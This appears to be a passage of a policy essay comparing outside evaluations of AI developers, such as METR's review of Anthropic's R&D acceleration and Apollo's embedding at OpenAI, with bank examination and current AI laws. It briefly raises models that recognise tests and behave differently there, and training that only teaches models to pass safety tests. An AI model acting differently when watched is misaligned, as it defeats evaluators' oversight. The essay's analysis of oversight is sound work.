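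Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. One limit is on publishing what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

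Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

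The assessors also differ in independence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. METR does no such work, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is too close to Anthropic socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw from some of this work.

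Bank examiners have a related problem. A 2009 review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating examiners between banks can help, but rotation is harder among AI developers when only a few organisations have the expertise and only one, METR, works at both companies.

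### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the first real test of what such access achieves. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models build their successors could outpace its safety work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

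METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. An outsider could have roughly estimated the acceleration from the scores of released models, but would have needed internal data to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

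Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

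METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also criticized a sentence in the published report that was consistent with the private estimate but left readers too confident. An auditor who saw only the published report could not have made this criticism.

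Reviewers can make some useful criticisms with far less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, although METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect the review. Checking evidence in this way is ordinary auditing and does not require a theory of how a catastrophe might happen.

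The public cannot check most of the November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public in this report, which is much broader than the narrow categories for redaction it announced in October. METR had begun the work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

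By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto publication and redact any part. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less sensitive information to redact. Deeper access probably means more redaction, because the evaluator's best evidence is then the company's most valuable information.

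On December 4, Anthropic declined to give a committee of the UK House of Commons the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. The commercial worry is reasonable, since a rival could copy a research method from a safety report, but it doesn't justify withholding the full report from every public authority.

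### What a statutory examiner could add

A bank examiner can act without the bank's agreement and, as Black and colleagues note, can order corrections. METR could tell Anthropic that "less than two" was misleading, but could not make the company change the sentence. Neither METR nor Transluce can require a developer to delay a model.

Regulators and contracted evaluators differ most when a company disagrees with them about something expensive. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed its risk management, after employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The limit lasted until 2025. The closest AI equivalent would be an order to stop training a larger model until the company fixed its monitoring, which no contracted evaluator could issue.

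Statutory power also affects what an examiner learns. Federal law makes it a crime to obstruct the examination of a bank, so an employee who hides a file risks prosecution. An Apollo evaluator who hears about a problem from an engineer may need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but it can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and the foundation connected with it.

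A regulator can also compare competitors. METR tried this in early 2026, in a voluntary pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The pilot is the nearest voluntary equivalent to bank supervisors examining several banks for the same weakness, but a company that expected to compare badly could have declined to take part.

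Evaluators have one advantage over examiners because they can publish. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could announce it the same day, and Transluce can say when restrictions affected its conclusions. This gives companies some reason to cooperate, if enough customers, investors and politicians care about such disclosures.

### What the law requires so far

Most of the law on frontier AI requires companies to disclose what they do, and leaves them to decide whether an outsider checks it.

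| Law | Main duties | Outside audit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Not required, but the company must describe how it used outside evaluators | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
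| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Not required by the Act itself, but the regulator can commission its own evaluation | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, the subject on which Transluce may not publish. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to worry Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家.

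California had come close to requiring audits with SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Under SB 813, introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself if someone sued over harm. The legislature did not pass it that year. The design would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but they could choose the most lenient certifier, as Countrywide could choose its regulator. Its effectiveness would depend on how readily the attorney general withdrew approval from bad certifiers.

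New York's law creates an office to oversee large AI developers and report on them every year. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. The law focuses on disclosure and does not set up routine inspections like those of banks, but a legislature that wanted them would have a suitable agency to start from.

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being an examiner. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Act reserves evaluations for cases where documents are not enough to determine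 whether the developer complies, or where there is a serious risk to investigate. It does not place resident staff in the company.

An EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, goes further than the Act itself on outside checks. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may be hard to police because so few qualified evaluators exist.

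The firmest US commitment to outside evaluation of AI developers is a promise by the companies themselves. Anthropic notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly keeps that pledge but falls short of Altman's own. A company can satisfy such a pledge by giving evaluators six weeks of limited access, much as an employer can satisfy Local Law 144 with a table of ratios.

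### Whether there is anything to audit

A discrimination audit counts an outcome that has already happened many times. Two competent auditors given the same 10,000 loan applications should calculate the same impact ratio, even if they disagree about what the bank should do. Severe AI accidents are rare or have never happened, so an auditor has few or no cases to count and no agreed measure to use instead.

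Testing cannot easily fill the gap. Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no disaster. If the chance of a disaster is *p* per test, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence takes about three million clean tests. If the developer's agents take 100 million actions a day, a rate just under one in a million would still mean almost 100 disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

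An early warning threshold of the kind Anthropic uses is much harder to apply than the four-fifths rule, because much depends on judgment even when data exist. METR used an index that combines results from many tests into one score, and estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

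Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A company can report good results on tests of its model's behaviour, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training merely taught the model to pass those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.

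This argument is a problem for the bank comparison, because bank supervision relies on confidential judgment. If experts are unsure how to interpret the evidence, readers have less reason to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

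Supporters can reply that bank failures are also rare, so examiners look for weaknesses that tend to come before a collapse. They rate a bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. An AI examiner could likewise check whether the company monitors all its internal agents, whether staff can stop a training run, and how quickly they investigate alarms.

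The reply is persuasive for these questions, which an outsider can answer from logs and interviews without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. It is less persuasive for the ratings. Bank supervisors know which weaknesses matter because many banks have failed, including 157 in the United States in 2010, and deposit insurance lets a country survive most such failures and learn from them. AI examiners have only near misses to learn from so far. METR helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and read thousands of log entries, according to IT之家. Together, such investigations could eventually show which warning signs matter, if companies report their incidents.

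Examiners can fail to act even when they have good indicators. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the examiners had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they had identified. The examiners had a legal right of entry, agreed measures and the power to give orders. An examiner of AI companies would start with weaker measures and face some of the most valuable firms in the world, so a law might have to state in advance which findings require a developer to stop.
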